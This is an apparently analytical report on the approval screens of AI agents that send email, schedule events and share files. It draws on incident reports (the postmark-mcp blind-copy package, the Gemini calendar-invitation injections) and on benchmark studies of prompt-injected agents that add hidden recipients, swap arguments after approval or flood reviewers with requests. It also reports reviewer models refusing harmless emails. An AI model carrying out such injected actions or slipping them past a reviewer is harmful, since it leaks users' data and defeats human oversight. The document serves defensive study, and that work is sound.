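If a company's pages can be wrong about whether its product sends email, we can infer very little from the absence of any mention of Bcc. The card may well show every recipient. A user could check this for one product on one day by asking it to prepare an email with a blind copy to their own second address, then looking at the card before and after opening the details.

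### Gmail, Outlook and their sharing dialogs

An agent can also save a draft and leave the user to send it. The mail program then displays the actual draft rather than a summary of it, but mail programs also hide some fields. In the 2025 web version of Gmail, a new message opened with a To line, and the Cc and Bcc fields appeared when the user clicked their names. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* tells users to click the field names to add recipients. Gmail also collapsed the recipient fields into a single line once the user moved to the body. Classic Outlook for Windows hid the Bcc field in new messages until the user turned it on from the Options tab.

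The reply address is harder to find. Gmail's compose window had no Reply-To line in 2025, so a user could read every line of an ordinary draft and still miss a changed reply address. Classic Outlook had a command called "Direct Replies To", which opened a separate box.

Gmail recently added a warning about hidden recipients, but it appears to the recipient rather than the sender. Google's *Prevent accidental disclosures with new Reply All warnings in Gmail* (2026), dated July 30, describes a banner for people who press "Reply All" on a message that doesn't list their address under To or Cc. The banner warns that replying would reveal that they received the message. Google changed its wording in September. The banner protects people whom a sender blind-copied on purpose, but it would not help a user approving an agent's draft.

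Calendar and file services generally display the names of people more prominently than their permissions. In 2025, Google Calendar's full event editor listed the guests above checkboxes that set whether they could modify the event, invite others and see the guest list. Outlook put similar settings, such as hiding the attendee list and allowing forwarding, in a "Response options" menu.

Google Drive's sharing dialog listed each person's role next to their name. A separate "General access" area showed whether the file was restricted or open to anyone with the link. The setting that lets editors share the file with others was behind an icon. OneDrive put the choice of link type in a settings panel. An approval card that read only "Share the report with your boss" would leave out the boss's role and any open link, both of which Drive's dialog showed before any click.

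### What MCP asks and what developers decide

The 2025 editions of the MCP specification recommend that clients, the programs that connect an agent to MCP servers, show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. They also recommend asking for confirmation before sensitive operations. Neither recommendation prescribes a layout, so a developer could reasonably claim to follow both with a client that puts the inputs behind a "Details" button. A new edition came out on July 28, 2026, so the current wording is worth checking.

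Servers can also show users their own text or screens. An MCP server can use a feature called elicitation to ask the user a question, such as whether to go ahead with an action. Kodathala and colleagues ran this feature in MCP's Python software kit and found that it passed the server's message to the client unchanged. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user chose "accept". The specification directs sensitive interactions to a different mode, so the result applies to the ordinary form and the clients that display it.

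Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a newer option, MCP Apps, that lets servers show interactive screens inside the conversation. A mail server could use one to show a complete compose window. The screen would come from the server rather than the agent, but it would be only as reliable as that server, which could add a recipient without showing it.

Many developers build their own approval screens with agent runtimes, the software frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested for binding. The full audit, from October 2026, covered ten runtimes. The researchers ran nine with a stub in place of the language model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behaviour. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model to run, so they read its released code instead.

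The audit's finding about display comes from reading source code and documentation. Every runtime that passes structured arguments leaves the developer to present them, and only OpenClaw includes a card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of what it shows. Kodathala and colleagues label such readings as judgments and exclude them from their counts. They explain that no experiment could settle the question without a reference display in each runtime. The finding therefore covers only what the runtimes provide to developers, and a developer who displays every argument can build a good card on any of them.

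The tests that Kodathala and colleagues ran covered the approval process around the screen. Besides finding binding gaps in several runtimes, they checked whether an agent could raise many requests at once. None of the runtimes they could measure set a limit, and in five, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. A reviewer with 20 cards has less time to check the address fields on each, even if every card is complete.

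Kodathala and colleagues also wrote test procedures for three commercial coding tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them, so their audit can't fill the gaps in the product table. Like the runtimes, Anthropic's kit for building agents passes the tool's name and input to the developer's code, which asks the user for approval. If the model has filled in a Bcc argument, the address reaches the developer's program, which may or may not display it.

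### One email with nine fields

For example, suppose an injected agent prepares the email to the boss as a reply in an existing conversation. It attaches the weekly report and adds an outsider's address to both Bcc and Reply-To. The agent fills in seven of the mail tool's nine arguments, omitting From, which the account supplies, and Cc, which should be empty.

The narrated summary in this example follows the one Kodathala and colleagues used, which names the file, the boss and the subject. The collapsed card is a composite, not a copy of any one product. It shows the connected account, the To line, the subject and the first line of the body, and the user has to click to see the rest. The full list shows every argument in the call.

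| Field | Content of the pending email | Narrated summary | Collapsed card before a click | Full argument list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From | The user's work address | No | Yes, as the connected account | No, because the account supplies it |
| Reply-To | The outsider | No | No | Yes |
| To | The boss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cc | Empty | No | No | No line, because the agent left it out |
| Bcc | The outsider | No | No | Yes |
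| Subject | "Weekly report" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Body | Three paragraphs | No | First line only | Yes |
| Attachments | The report | File name | No | File name or identifier |
| Thread | The conversation with the boss | No | No | Identifier only |

The narrated summary shows three fields, and the collapsed card shows three in full and part of a fourth. Everything they show is accurate, but neither includes the outsider's address. The full list has seven lines, two of which include the address. Tests with reviewers are needed to determine whether people or software make better use of the longer list.

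Even the full list doesn't show the reviewer everything. A thread identifier is usually a string of letters and numbers, so the reviewer can see that the email belongs to a conversation but not which one. An attachment may also appear as a file identifier, which would make the finished report hard to tell from an earlier draft. If the program lists arguments alphabetically, Bcc comes before the body but Reply-To comes after it, and a three-paragraph body could push Reply-To off a phone screen. The card that Kodathala and colleagues built shortens long values and lets the reviewer expand them.

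A list of arguments also can't include values that the mail service adds later. If the agent had left Reply-To out of the call and the account settings contained the outsider's address, Gmail would add that address when it sent the email, but the card would have no Reply-To line. To show the address, the program that draws the card would have to check the account settings as well as the call. It could look up the name of the conversation and the attached file at the same time.

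## Which fields attackers have changed: incident and vulnerability reports

When Gmail adds a stored reply address to an outgoing email, a well-designed approval card can look that address up. The card offers much less protection against a mail tool that adds a recipient in its own code, as postmark-mcp did in September 2025 to copy messages to its publisher. The rest of the evidence comes from security researchers' attacks on commercial assistants, using test accounts, and from criminal mailbox break-ins that involved no AI agent.

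Because these kinds of evidence deserve different weight, each field gets a grade. "Used in a real attack" means that someone used the field against people who had not agreed to a test. "Shown on a live product" means that researchers made a commercial assistant change the field. "Known from human account takeovers" means that intruders have logged in to a mailbox and changed its settings by hand or with a script. "No confirmed case" means that there are reports about the field, but none establishes that an injected agent changed it on a live product. "Not searched" means that nobody looked for agent cases before compiling the table, so the lack of an example is not evidence that no case exists.

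### Blind copies: the postmark-mcp package

Postmark delivers email for companies, including password resets and receipts. Its developers had published an MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants could send email through the service. On September 15, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), a developer using the name phanpak uploaded a copy to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The copy had the same name as the original. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address phanpak controlled. Postmark said it had no part in the package and had not put its own server on npm before the incident.

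This attack used a malicious tool server, not a prompt injection. The server added the outsider's address after receiving the agent's call, when it forwarded the email to Postmark, so a full list of the agent's arguments would have helped a reviewer no more than a one-line summary.

Koi, the security company that discovered the added line, also says that the agent had no way to detect the Bcc field and saw only a tool that worked. Elsewhere Koi faults AI assistants for sending the copies without question. That criticism seems misplaced, because the assistant never received the extra address and so couldn't have questioned it.

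Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), a security advisory, tells users to search their email logs for blind copies to the publisher's domain, and Koi gives the same advice. The user's Sent folder probably would not have shown these copies, because an email sent through a delivery service does not normally pass through the user's own Gmail or Outlook account.

After Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but the tool would keep sending blind copies from machines where it was already running until someone removed it. Koi and Snyk advise replacing any password or key that had passed through the tool. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that anyone who had used the genuine server from GitHub would not have been affected.

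#### How many emails

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of the package, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, when the package had been on npm for ten days. The weekly figure therefore accounts for nearly all the downloads, and the package had not been available long enough to sustain that rate for several weeks.

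Koi's best-known number, 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, is an estimate built on three assumptions:

- 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.
- Each active download belonged to a separate organisation, which makes 300 organisations.
- Each organisation sent between 10 and 50 emails a day through the tool.

Koi admits its estimate is a guess, and its report doesn't count the messages that reached the publisher or name any affected organisation. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a package is used, because one developer may install it many times and automated systems also download it. If 2% of the downloads had been active instead of 20%, the same calculation would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine applies the 20% to 15,000 users, which would make 3,000 organisations, but it reports 300.

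The dates also cast doubt on part of Koi's account, in which the tool worked well for months and became essential to its users' work before it became malicious. The publisher did release 15 clean versions first, but if he uploaded the package on September 15, he released them all within about two days. Koi exposed the malicious version eight days after it appeared.

The attack was still real. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the package began stealing email through Bcc in version 1.0.16, and Snyk rates the package as "Attacked", not merely as open to attack. These records are not fully independent, since Snyk credits Koi's researcher with the discovery. They show what the code did, but not how much mail it took. The amount may matter little to an individual victim, because one intercepted password-reset message could be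 enough to let an attacker take over an account.

#### Whose fault, and what it says about agents

Koi concludes that MCP's whole model is broken. Semgrep disagrees, describing the protocol as simple rather than insecure by design, and the attack as a familiar software supply chain attack adapted to MCP. Semgrep is more convincing about the mechanism, because the same line in an ordinary email library would have copied the same messages with no AI involved. But people watch less closely when an agent sends the email. A programmer who writes code to send email may read the library or test its output, while someone who asks an assistant to send a report sees neither the code nor the output.

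The gap between what a person approves and what happens also exists outside email. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that Pillar Security found in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Planted text could lead Cursor to change settings in the user's command-line environment, so that a harmless-looking command the user approved would run the attacker's code.

None of these incident reports shows an injected agent writing an outsider into the Bcc argument itself on a live product. Kodathala and colleagues constructed the hidden copy in their example, and other researchers have staged similar attacks in benchmarks with simulated mailboxes.

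### Calendar events: two sets of findings on Gemini

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini leak a user's private meetings. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attacker planted text in the invitation's description. When the user later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read that description with the rest of the calendar. It then created a new event, summarized the user's meetings in the new event's description, and gave the user a harmless answer. CyberInsider adds that the user did not have to click a link, approve anything or even open the attacker's invitation.

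The new event's description contained the data, and its visibility setting determined who could read it. The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that the event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". CyberInsider also says the attacker's access depended on the organisation's sharing settings. Many companies let employees see one another's calendars but hide the details of private meetings. If the new event had ordinary visibility, copying a private meeting's details into it would have shown them to everyone with access to the calendar. A reviewer would not have detected this by checking the guest list.

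TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* gives a different version, in which Gemini also added the attacker to the event. This matters because an attacker added as a guest could be anyone with an email address, whereas one who relies on visibility must already be able to read the victim's calendar, as a colleague might. Miggo, as quoted in the press, mentions only visibility, so the added guest remains unconfirmed.

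The choice of calendar can widen the audience too. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Google had just begun letting Gemini create events on a user's secondary calendars. A shared team calendar has more readers than a personal one, so an approval card that showed the title, time and guests but not the calendar would omit a field that determines who can read the event.

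An event description is ordinary text, not a metadata field in itself. It became a way to leak data because someone else could read it and the user had no reason to look at it. Praetorian, another security company, drew a broader lesson from a separate flaw, in which an assistant wrote its confidential instructions into form fields. The Hacker News quotes the company's view that any field, log, database entry or file a language model can write to may be used to leak data. On that view, no list of risky fields can be complete, and a reviewer needs to know who can read everything the agent writes.

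Miggo's attack would also have been easier for a reviewer to catch than the blind copy on the boss's report. The user had only asked a question, so an attentive reviewer would have found a request to approve a new event odd enough to refuse. The attack would be harder to catch if the user had asked for a meeting and got one with too much information in its description, because a single approval would cover both the meeting and the extra information.

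#### The 2025 study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, had already shown that calendar invitations could carry planted text to Gemini. Using their own accounts, they demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a way to share something with them, which in the calendar attacks was an invitation with planted text in its title. A user setting controls whether the calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds.

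In one scenario, Gemini deleted an event from the user's calendar when the user asked about the week's schedule. The researchers also had it insert events. In another scenario, Gemini used the phone's browser to open a web address that included the titles of six meetings, and a server recorded the titles.

The attacks in this study used the title of an incoming invitation, which is input to the agent. In response, the agent added or removed whole events, or made a request to a website. None of the calendar scenarios changed a guest list or visibility setting. The study is good evidence that strangers can get instructions to a calendar assistant, but it doesn't show an assistant altering one field of an event the user had asked for.

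Some of the attacks took effect only after the user's next message, which might be a simple "thanks". If an approval request appeared then, it would show an action unrelated to what the user had just typed. The user might become suspicious, or assume the action was left over from the earlier request.

#### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and their paper includes Google's reply. Google described three changes. It required explicit approval for more operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or connected devices. It improved detection and removal of suspicious web addresses, which is directly relevant to the leaked meeting titles. It also added classifiers, programs that try to recognise planted instructions and filter them out. Google tested the changes internally by rerunning the original attacks and variations on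 them.

The researchers estimated that their proposed defences would lower the risk of deleted events from medium to very low and the risk of leaked meetings from very high to medium. They based these ratings on how much skill, equipment and time they judged an attacker would then need, and did not test them by attacking a defended system.

Miggo's finding came less than a year after Google's reply and tests Google's changes more directly, though with only one attack. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told BleepingComputer that the attack got past the protections Google added after the earlier study. Google had also promised wider use of approval requests, yet Gemini created Miggo's event without one. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Google did not class creating an event as sensitive or the attack avoided the request.

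SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed and fixed the vulnerability Miggo reported. Android Authority mentions new protections without describing them. Users can't tell from this coverage whether Gemini now asks for approval before it creates an event, or whether that request would show the event's description and visibility.

### Mailbox rules: evidence from account takeovers

The evidence on mailbox rules is different because it comes from real, large-scale crime that didn't involve AI agents. Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365* reports that about 10% of the compromised Microsoft 365 accounts it examined from the last quarter of 2025 had malicious rules. Intruders created these rules soon after taking control of the accounts. TechRadar's *'It's more common than you think'* reports that in some cases they did so five seconds after taking control.

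That speed suggests that the attackers used a script, which is different from using an injected agent. A Proofpoint researcher told SC Media that attackers could create the rules manually, with a hacking tool or through malware. In each case, the attacker already has the access that an injected agent would otherwise provide.

The 10% is a share of accounts that criminals had already broken into, not of mailboxes in general. It also includes rules that don't forward mail. Proofpoint found that the rules mostly deleted or moved messages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat* names Archive and RSS Subscriptions as typical destinations, since few people look there. The share of compromised accounts with a forwarding rule is presumably well below 10%, though none of these reports gives it.

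Criminals prefer rules that hide mail, and a reviewer looking for a suspicious recipient would approve them. A rule that deletes security alerts, or moves a supplier's questions to a folder the owner doesn't read, contains no outside address. According to Proofpoint, intruders combine such rules with forged sender domains to take over conversations and impersonate the mailbox's owner. These rules keep the owner from seeing messages that would reveal the fraud.

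SC Media explains that existing rules also keep forwarding or suppressing mail after a password change. The owner has to find and delete them, and would have to do the same with a rule that an agent had created. TechRadar describes this as attackers keeping their access, which is a slight overstatement because a new password can shut the intruder out of the account itself. Many of the malicious rules were named with just one or two punctuation marks, which makes them easy to overlook in a list but fairly easy to recognise for someone who knows to look for such names.

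An agent hijacked by prompt injection could create the same rules if it had the right permission, although provider blocks on forwarding would stop some of them. Whether any agent has done so is marked "not searched" in this report. Proofpoint's figures provide little evidence on this, because the quarter they cover ended six months before Anthropic gave Claude's Microsoft 365 connector tools for updating mailbox settings. At least one widely used assistant therefore lacked that way of creating rules at the time.

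### Reply addresses, sharing permissions and document metadata

Agent cases involving these three fields are also marked "not searched", so published examples may well exist. The reports on other fields provide only indirect evidence about these three.

A changed reply address would send the supplier's or colleague's next message to the criminal, which is also the aim of the hijacked conversations that Proofpoint describes. The intruders in those cases could read the mailbox itself and use rules to hide incoming messages. Someone who can only influence an agent lacks that access, so a diverted reply might be more attractive to them. This is a guess about motive, and the takeover figures are not evidence for or against it.

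In the study by Nassi and colleagues, an attacker can share a document with the victim to put planted text where Gemini will read it, but this does not change the permissions on the victim's own files. Miggo's attack suggests that an attacker might not need to change any permissions. If the attacker can get the agent to write private information somewhere the attacker can already read, such as a shared calendar or folder, the permissions stay the same, and a card that highlights changes to sharing settings would not flag the leak.

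Document metadata seems less useful to an attacker than a recipient field, because the attacker would already have to be receiving the file, perhaps as a customer or the other side in a negotiation. Ordinary mistakes may well be a larger problem here than attacks, but the incident reports on agents don't include counts of either.

### The graded record

The table separates the two ways a blind copy can arise, because the approval screen can help with one and not the other.

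| Field | Grade | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copy added by a tool server | Used in a real attack: postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Every email sent through the tool also went to its publisher | The publisher deleted the package; users had to remove installed copies and replace exposed credentials |
| Blind copy added by an injected agent | No confirmed case; constructed examples and benchmarks only | An outsider would receive the user's email | None reported |
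| Event description, readable through the calendar's sharing settings | Shown on a live product: Gemini, January 2026 | People with access to the calendar could read private meeting details | Google added protections that press accounts do not describe |
| Extra calendar guest | No confirmed case; TechRadar reports one, but Miggo's quoted words do not | The guest could read the event | Covered by Google's fix, if it happened |
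| Forwarding and other mailbox rules | Known from human account takeovers; agent cases not searched | The rule deletes, hides or forwards mail, even after a password change | The owner deletes the rule |
| Reply address | Not searched | Replies would go to another address | Not searched |
| File-sharing permissions | Not searched | More people could open or edit a file | Not searched |
| Document metadata | Not searched | Recipients could read comments, earlier text or author details | Not searched |

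A field's place in this table depends partly on what researchers find worth demonstrating. Nassi and colleagues wrote that they wanted to shatter the belief that attacks on live AI products require rare expertise and expensive equipment. Their scenarios include opening a window in an apartment and streaming video of the user, which make that point more vividly than adding a name to a guest list would. They also reported their findings through a Google programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its AI products. Smaller mail and calendar tools without such a programme probably get less attention.

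The number of articles is a poor measure of the number of cases. The details of the Gemini flaw above came from six outlets, but all of them trace back to one report by Miggo. Koi, Miggo and Proofpoint sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in making the problem look large. That is a reason to be careful with estimates like Koi's daily total, but a weaker reason to doubt the technical findings, since Postmark confirmed the blind copying and Google confirmed the calendar flaw.

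Hidden copies are hard to discover, but the one known case was unusually easy to catch. The publisher of postmark-mcp put the extra recipient into public code that was the same for every user, and Koi's software flagged the change when the new version came out, so no victim had to notice a stray copy. Even so, Koi asks of other MCP servers, "How would you even know?" If an agent hijacked by prompt injection added a blind copy to one email, there would be no altered package to examine, and the evidence would be a line in one person's Sent folder or a mail server's log.

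Willing (2026), in *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited a flaw that let attackers extract personal data from Copilot. Such a statement is only as reliable as the records behind it. When an assistant acts with the user's own permissions, the records of an event or email that an attacker induced may look much like those of one that the user requested.

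## Tests with software reviewers

A blind copy may leave little trace once the email has gone, so the approval screen is one of the few places where a reviewer could stop it. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models review the email to the boss with an outsider in the Bcc field. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's own description of it and refused it when they read the trusted card. One model approved the email because the action matched the user's request exactly, then refused it after reading the card because the user had never asked for the extra recipient.

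Because the description left out the blind copy, a more capable model would have had nothing more to go on.

Some products already let a model approve actions. Kodathala and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Auto mode became the default in 2026.

### How the test worked

Kodathala and colleagues wrote 23 attack items and 11 harmless items that resembled attacks, such as an email that the user did want to send to two people. The attack items include added recipients, false descriptions and look-alike web addresses, and they overlap with the paper's wider catalogue of attacks on the approval process. For each item, the reviewing model read the user's request as typed and one of three views of the pending action: the agent's description, the trusted card with that description in a box marked as untrusted, or the card without that box. The model had to approve or refuse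 the action and give a one-sentence reason.

A program picked the newest model that each of nine companies offered on an online marketplace, plus a cheaper model from six of them. The models included Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. Each model judged every item four times in each view, for a total of 6,120 decisions. The run cost $8.48, so other researchers could cheaply repeat it with a different card.

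The set-up makes the reviewer's task easier. Each model had instructions to approve only what the user had asked for, and the request appeared next to the action. A person approving an email between meetings gets no such instruction and may have to remember the request.

### What the models caught

Over all 23 attack items, the models refused 30% of attacks when they read the description and 98% when they read the card. Every model improved. The worst refused 13% from the description and 90% from the card, and the best refused 52% and 100%. For attacks that added recipients, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%.

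The result for added recipients comes from three emails, which added a blind copy, an ordinary copy or a second address in the main recipient list. Each view produced up to 180 decisions, all of them repeated judgments of these three emails. The decisions are good evidence that current models notice an unrequested address on a short card, but weaker evidence that they would notice one in an email with a dozen legitimate recipients and a long body.

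The 30% depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. When an attack used a look-alike character in a web address, the agent's description repeated the address, and the models caught 96% of these attacks from the description alone. But one attack item and one harmless item had identical descriptions, so no reviewer who saw only the descriptions could have told them apart. Including more look-alike addresses would have raised the 30% without any change in the models. The comparison for added recipients doesn't have this problem, because none of those descriptions mentioned the extra address.

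On the card, the models did worst with plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped or a domain close to the right one, catching 88% of them. The outsider's address in the blind-copy example began with "collector", which made it fairly easy to spot. A hidden recipient would be harder to spot if an attacker had registered a domain resembling the employer's, especially if the user had asked for the report to go to several colleagues.

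The experiment also doesn't show which part of the card helped the models catch the blind copy. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test a plain list of arguments without the title and warning line, though many products show something closer to that when a user clicks "Details". The models would probably have caught the blind copy on a short plain list too, but the title and warning might matter more in a longer email.

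Once the models could see the card, the agent's description did little harm. Removing the box that contained it changed at most 2 of the 34 paired decisions for any model.

### Harmless requests that the models refused

The models refused no harmless requests when judging from the agent's description, but with the card they refused 16% of them, or 103 decisions. Of those refusals, 88 were over placeholder text in the test material. The researchers had put a dummy string where the body of an email or the contents of an upload would normally go. The card reproduced this string but the description didn't, and the models refused on the grounds that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report.

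Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The other 15 all concerned one item, whose memo mentioned an earlier credit that the user hadn't brought up.

The 2% figure assumes that the models would have approved the same emails if they had contained realistic text. That seems likely, but nobody reran the test. Real calls also have odd-looking contents, such as file identifiers, and a model might object to those too. The harmless items were also designed to look suspicious, so neither 2% nor 16% is a forecast for everyday email.

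The placeholder text can't explain much of the models' success against attacks. They refused 1,348 attack cards and complained about the placeholder text in only 81 of them, mostly while also complaining about the real change. If all 81 counted as misses, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

| Reviewing model | Attacks caught from the description | Attacks caught from the card | Harmless requests refused with the card |
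|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |

The table shows some of the 15 models. Gemini 4 Argon caught every attack on the card and refused no harmless requests, so a reviewer can be effective without being overcautious, at least on this small set. The two OpenAI models refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Users would probably turn off a reviewer that blocked that many legitimate emails.

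### A reviewer who reads the card and one who doesn't

Kodathala and colleagues also wrote simple programs to stand in for human reviewers and tested them on AgentDojo, which simulates an office account, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. The actions came from the benchmark's recorded calls rather than from a language model. For each of 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, the researchers inserted the attacker's calls before the last important step of the user's task. The agent then asked for approval of the attacker's call while describing the call the user was waiting for.

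One program compared the screen with the user's task. It let 54% of attacks succeed when the screen showed the agent's description, and 3% when it showed the trusted card. The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the system allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. In the office account, which holds the email, calendar and files, the rate fell from 46% to zero.

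Another reviewer program treated the agent's description as true whenever it appeared. The attack succeeded against this program 54% of the time with or without the card, because the card still included the description in its untrusted box. Removing the box lowered the success rate to 5%.

Neither program is a realistic stand-in for a person. The comparing program checks the whole card against the correct card for the task, which Kodathala and colleagues call circular and better than any person could do. The trusting program was built to ignore the card, so its 54% result follows almost directly from that design. Together, the results show that the card can cut attacks nearly to zero, but only if the reviewer reads it. The language models behaved much more like the comparing program. No people took part, so these tests don't show whether people would do the same.

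The replay is also a poor match for a blind copy because it inserted complete calls, which correspond to a second email to the outsider, and left the user's own email unchanged. Only the three items the language models judged provide evidence about a changed field inside a legitimate email.

### Showing only the payee and the amount

In one comparison, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only the payee and amount, a design borrowed from bank transactions, compared with 6% when it showed the full card. The agent in this test described its actions honestly, and the reviewer was a program that read the main parts of the card and sometimes missed a difference. Kodathala and colleagues attribute the gap to the email subjects, bodies and extra recipients that the short screen leaves out.

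The researchers chose this program's error rates. For example, they assumed it would miss a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign 20% of the time, and a plainly different domain 5% of the time. The size of the result would change with different assumptions. Its direction seems more reliable, because no reviewer can object to a recipient who isn't on the screen.

The short screen, which showed only the payee and amount, did better than the full card when the agent lied and the reviewer believed whatever the agent wrote. Attacks then succeeded 18% of the time with the short screen and 54% with the full card, because the short screen left out the agent's description. A designer could get most of that benefit by removing the description from the full card and keeping the other fields.

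### Standing permissions, repeated requests and later changes

Several of the paper's other results concern problems that remain when the card is accurate. In these tests, the agent was fully compromised and followed a script, and the reviewers were again simulated rather than human.

The card offered an "allow similar" option, a standing permission for later emails to the same recipients. This helped one reviewer program and hurt another. The program that occasionally missed a difference let an attacker's new recipient through 20% of the time when it had to judge each email, and never when it had granted the permission for the original recipient. For a careless program, which approved without reading 30% of the time, the option raised the failure rate from 30% to 70%, because one approval given without reading could cover a series of later emails.

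An agent could also get past the reviewer by submitting many requests. With no limit on requests, the attack always eventually succeeded against the program that sometimes missed differences. Limiting the number of requests reduced the success rate to between 45% and 60%, but each request still gave the attacker another chance.

Asking less often didn't solve the problem either. In a simulation where every prompt made the reviewer slightly more likely to approve the next, an attack succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, and most of those attacks succeeded through actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking depended on the researchers' assumptions about tiredness, so the results don't establish how often a mail assistant should ask.

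The results were clearer for changes made after approval. An attacker who swapped the arguments afterwards succeeded every time if the approval covered a whole session, but never if it was bound to a specific call. This is almost true by definition, but it confirms that the researchers' software worked as intended, and the runtime audit found several frameworks that would have permitted the swap.

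Moving the card to the user's phone had no measurable benefit. A card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of the "allow similar" option. However, the attacker could not tamper with the computer's display in these experiments, and a phone would be most useful against that kind of tampering.

### Whether agents make such changes in the first place

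All of these tests begin with an agent the attacker already controls. Before a hidden recipient can reach the approval screen, the agent must follow the planted text and fill in the field. Gong and colleagues found in their AgentDojo tests that injections close to the user's request succeeded more often than unrelated ones, but they didn't measure added recipients separately.

AgentDojo would allow such a measurement. In the code released in 2024, the office account's email tool takes recipients, a subject, a body, attachments, and Cc and Bcc addresses. Its calendar tools take participants, and its file tool takes the person to share with and their level of access. A researcher could plant text telling the agent to add a Bcc address to an email the user requested, then count how often each model complies. The tools have no argument for a reply address, a forwarding rule or a document's metadata.

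In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in more realistic surroundings. They built 120 cases in workspaces for software, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations, each with 50 to 60 files and a cast of colleagues. Each case had text planted in one email, web page or file of working instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a conversation of up to 64 turns. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action.

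When the planted text arrived by email, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75% against GPT-5.1. The reviewer test by Kodathala and colleagues used newer models from all five companies, so these rates may not apply to the agents people use now. The rates also varied with the agent framework. On another framework, Nanobot, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 62.5%.

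While developing the email attacks, Wei and colleagues noticed that adding to work the agent was already doing succeeded far more often than requesting something new. An agent writing a summary would include a confidential reference in it, but would refuse to send a file of secrets to a personal address. They describe the most effective attacks as ones that leave the agent's task alone and change only what the agent includes. Adding a hidden blind copy follows the same strategy, and their observation is the best support in these papers for the idea that small changes are easier to induce. However, they give no rates for the comparison, and their attacks added to the visible text, not the list of recipients.

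The results by type of harm give mixed evidence about blind copies. Sonnet 4.6 put confidential data into documents it was writing in 65% of the cases testing for this, but it never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address. GPT-5.1 forwarded them about 60% of the time. Blind-copying an outsider on an ordinary email is a small addition, like the first kind of case, but it also sends information to a stranger, like the second. The closest match may be the cases in which the attacker replaced a recipient, account number or other destination. Sonnet 4.6 accepted roughly a third of those replacements, and the other models accepted more than half.

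These rates come from refined attacks. Wei and colleagues discarded four generations of email designs before the fifth succeeded consistently, and the emails claimed to come from coworkers whom the agent knew. The agents always rejected requests from unknown addresses, so a single crude message from a stranger should succeed much less often. Longer conversations helped the attacker. On eight financial cases, the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 50% after 10 turns and 77.5% after 64.

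In one attack in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker rewrites the descriptions of three tools and uses the email tool's description to instruct the agent to blind-copy an outsider on every message. Unlike in the postmark-mcp case, the agent would fill in the Bcc argument itself, so an approval card that showed every field would display the outsider's address.

The paper doesn't separate the effect of the blind copy from that of the other two changes, and even the combined result is hard to interpret. With no defence in place, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode behaved unsafely on 50% of 200 tasks under this attack and on 46.5% of the same tasks without any attack, a difference of seven tasks. Lin and colleagues counted any unsafe behaviour as a successful attack, and a safe agent should have refused many of the tasks anyway, so the 50% can't be read as the rate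 at which the agent added a blind copy.

### Fields that the benchmarks leave out

None of these studies reports how often agents add a hidden recipient, and they cover most of the other fields even less. The table omits Wei and colleagues, who sorted their results by type of harm rather than by field.

| Group of fields | Items in the test by Kodathala and colleagues | Arguments in AgentDojo's office tools | Attacks by Lin and colleagues |
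|---|---|---|---|
| Copy fields | Three, counting one in the main recipient list | Cc and Bcc | A blind copy, with no separate result |
| Reply fields | None | None | None |
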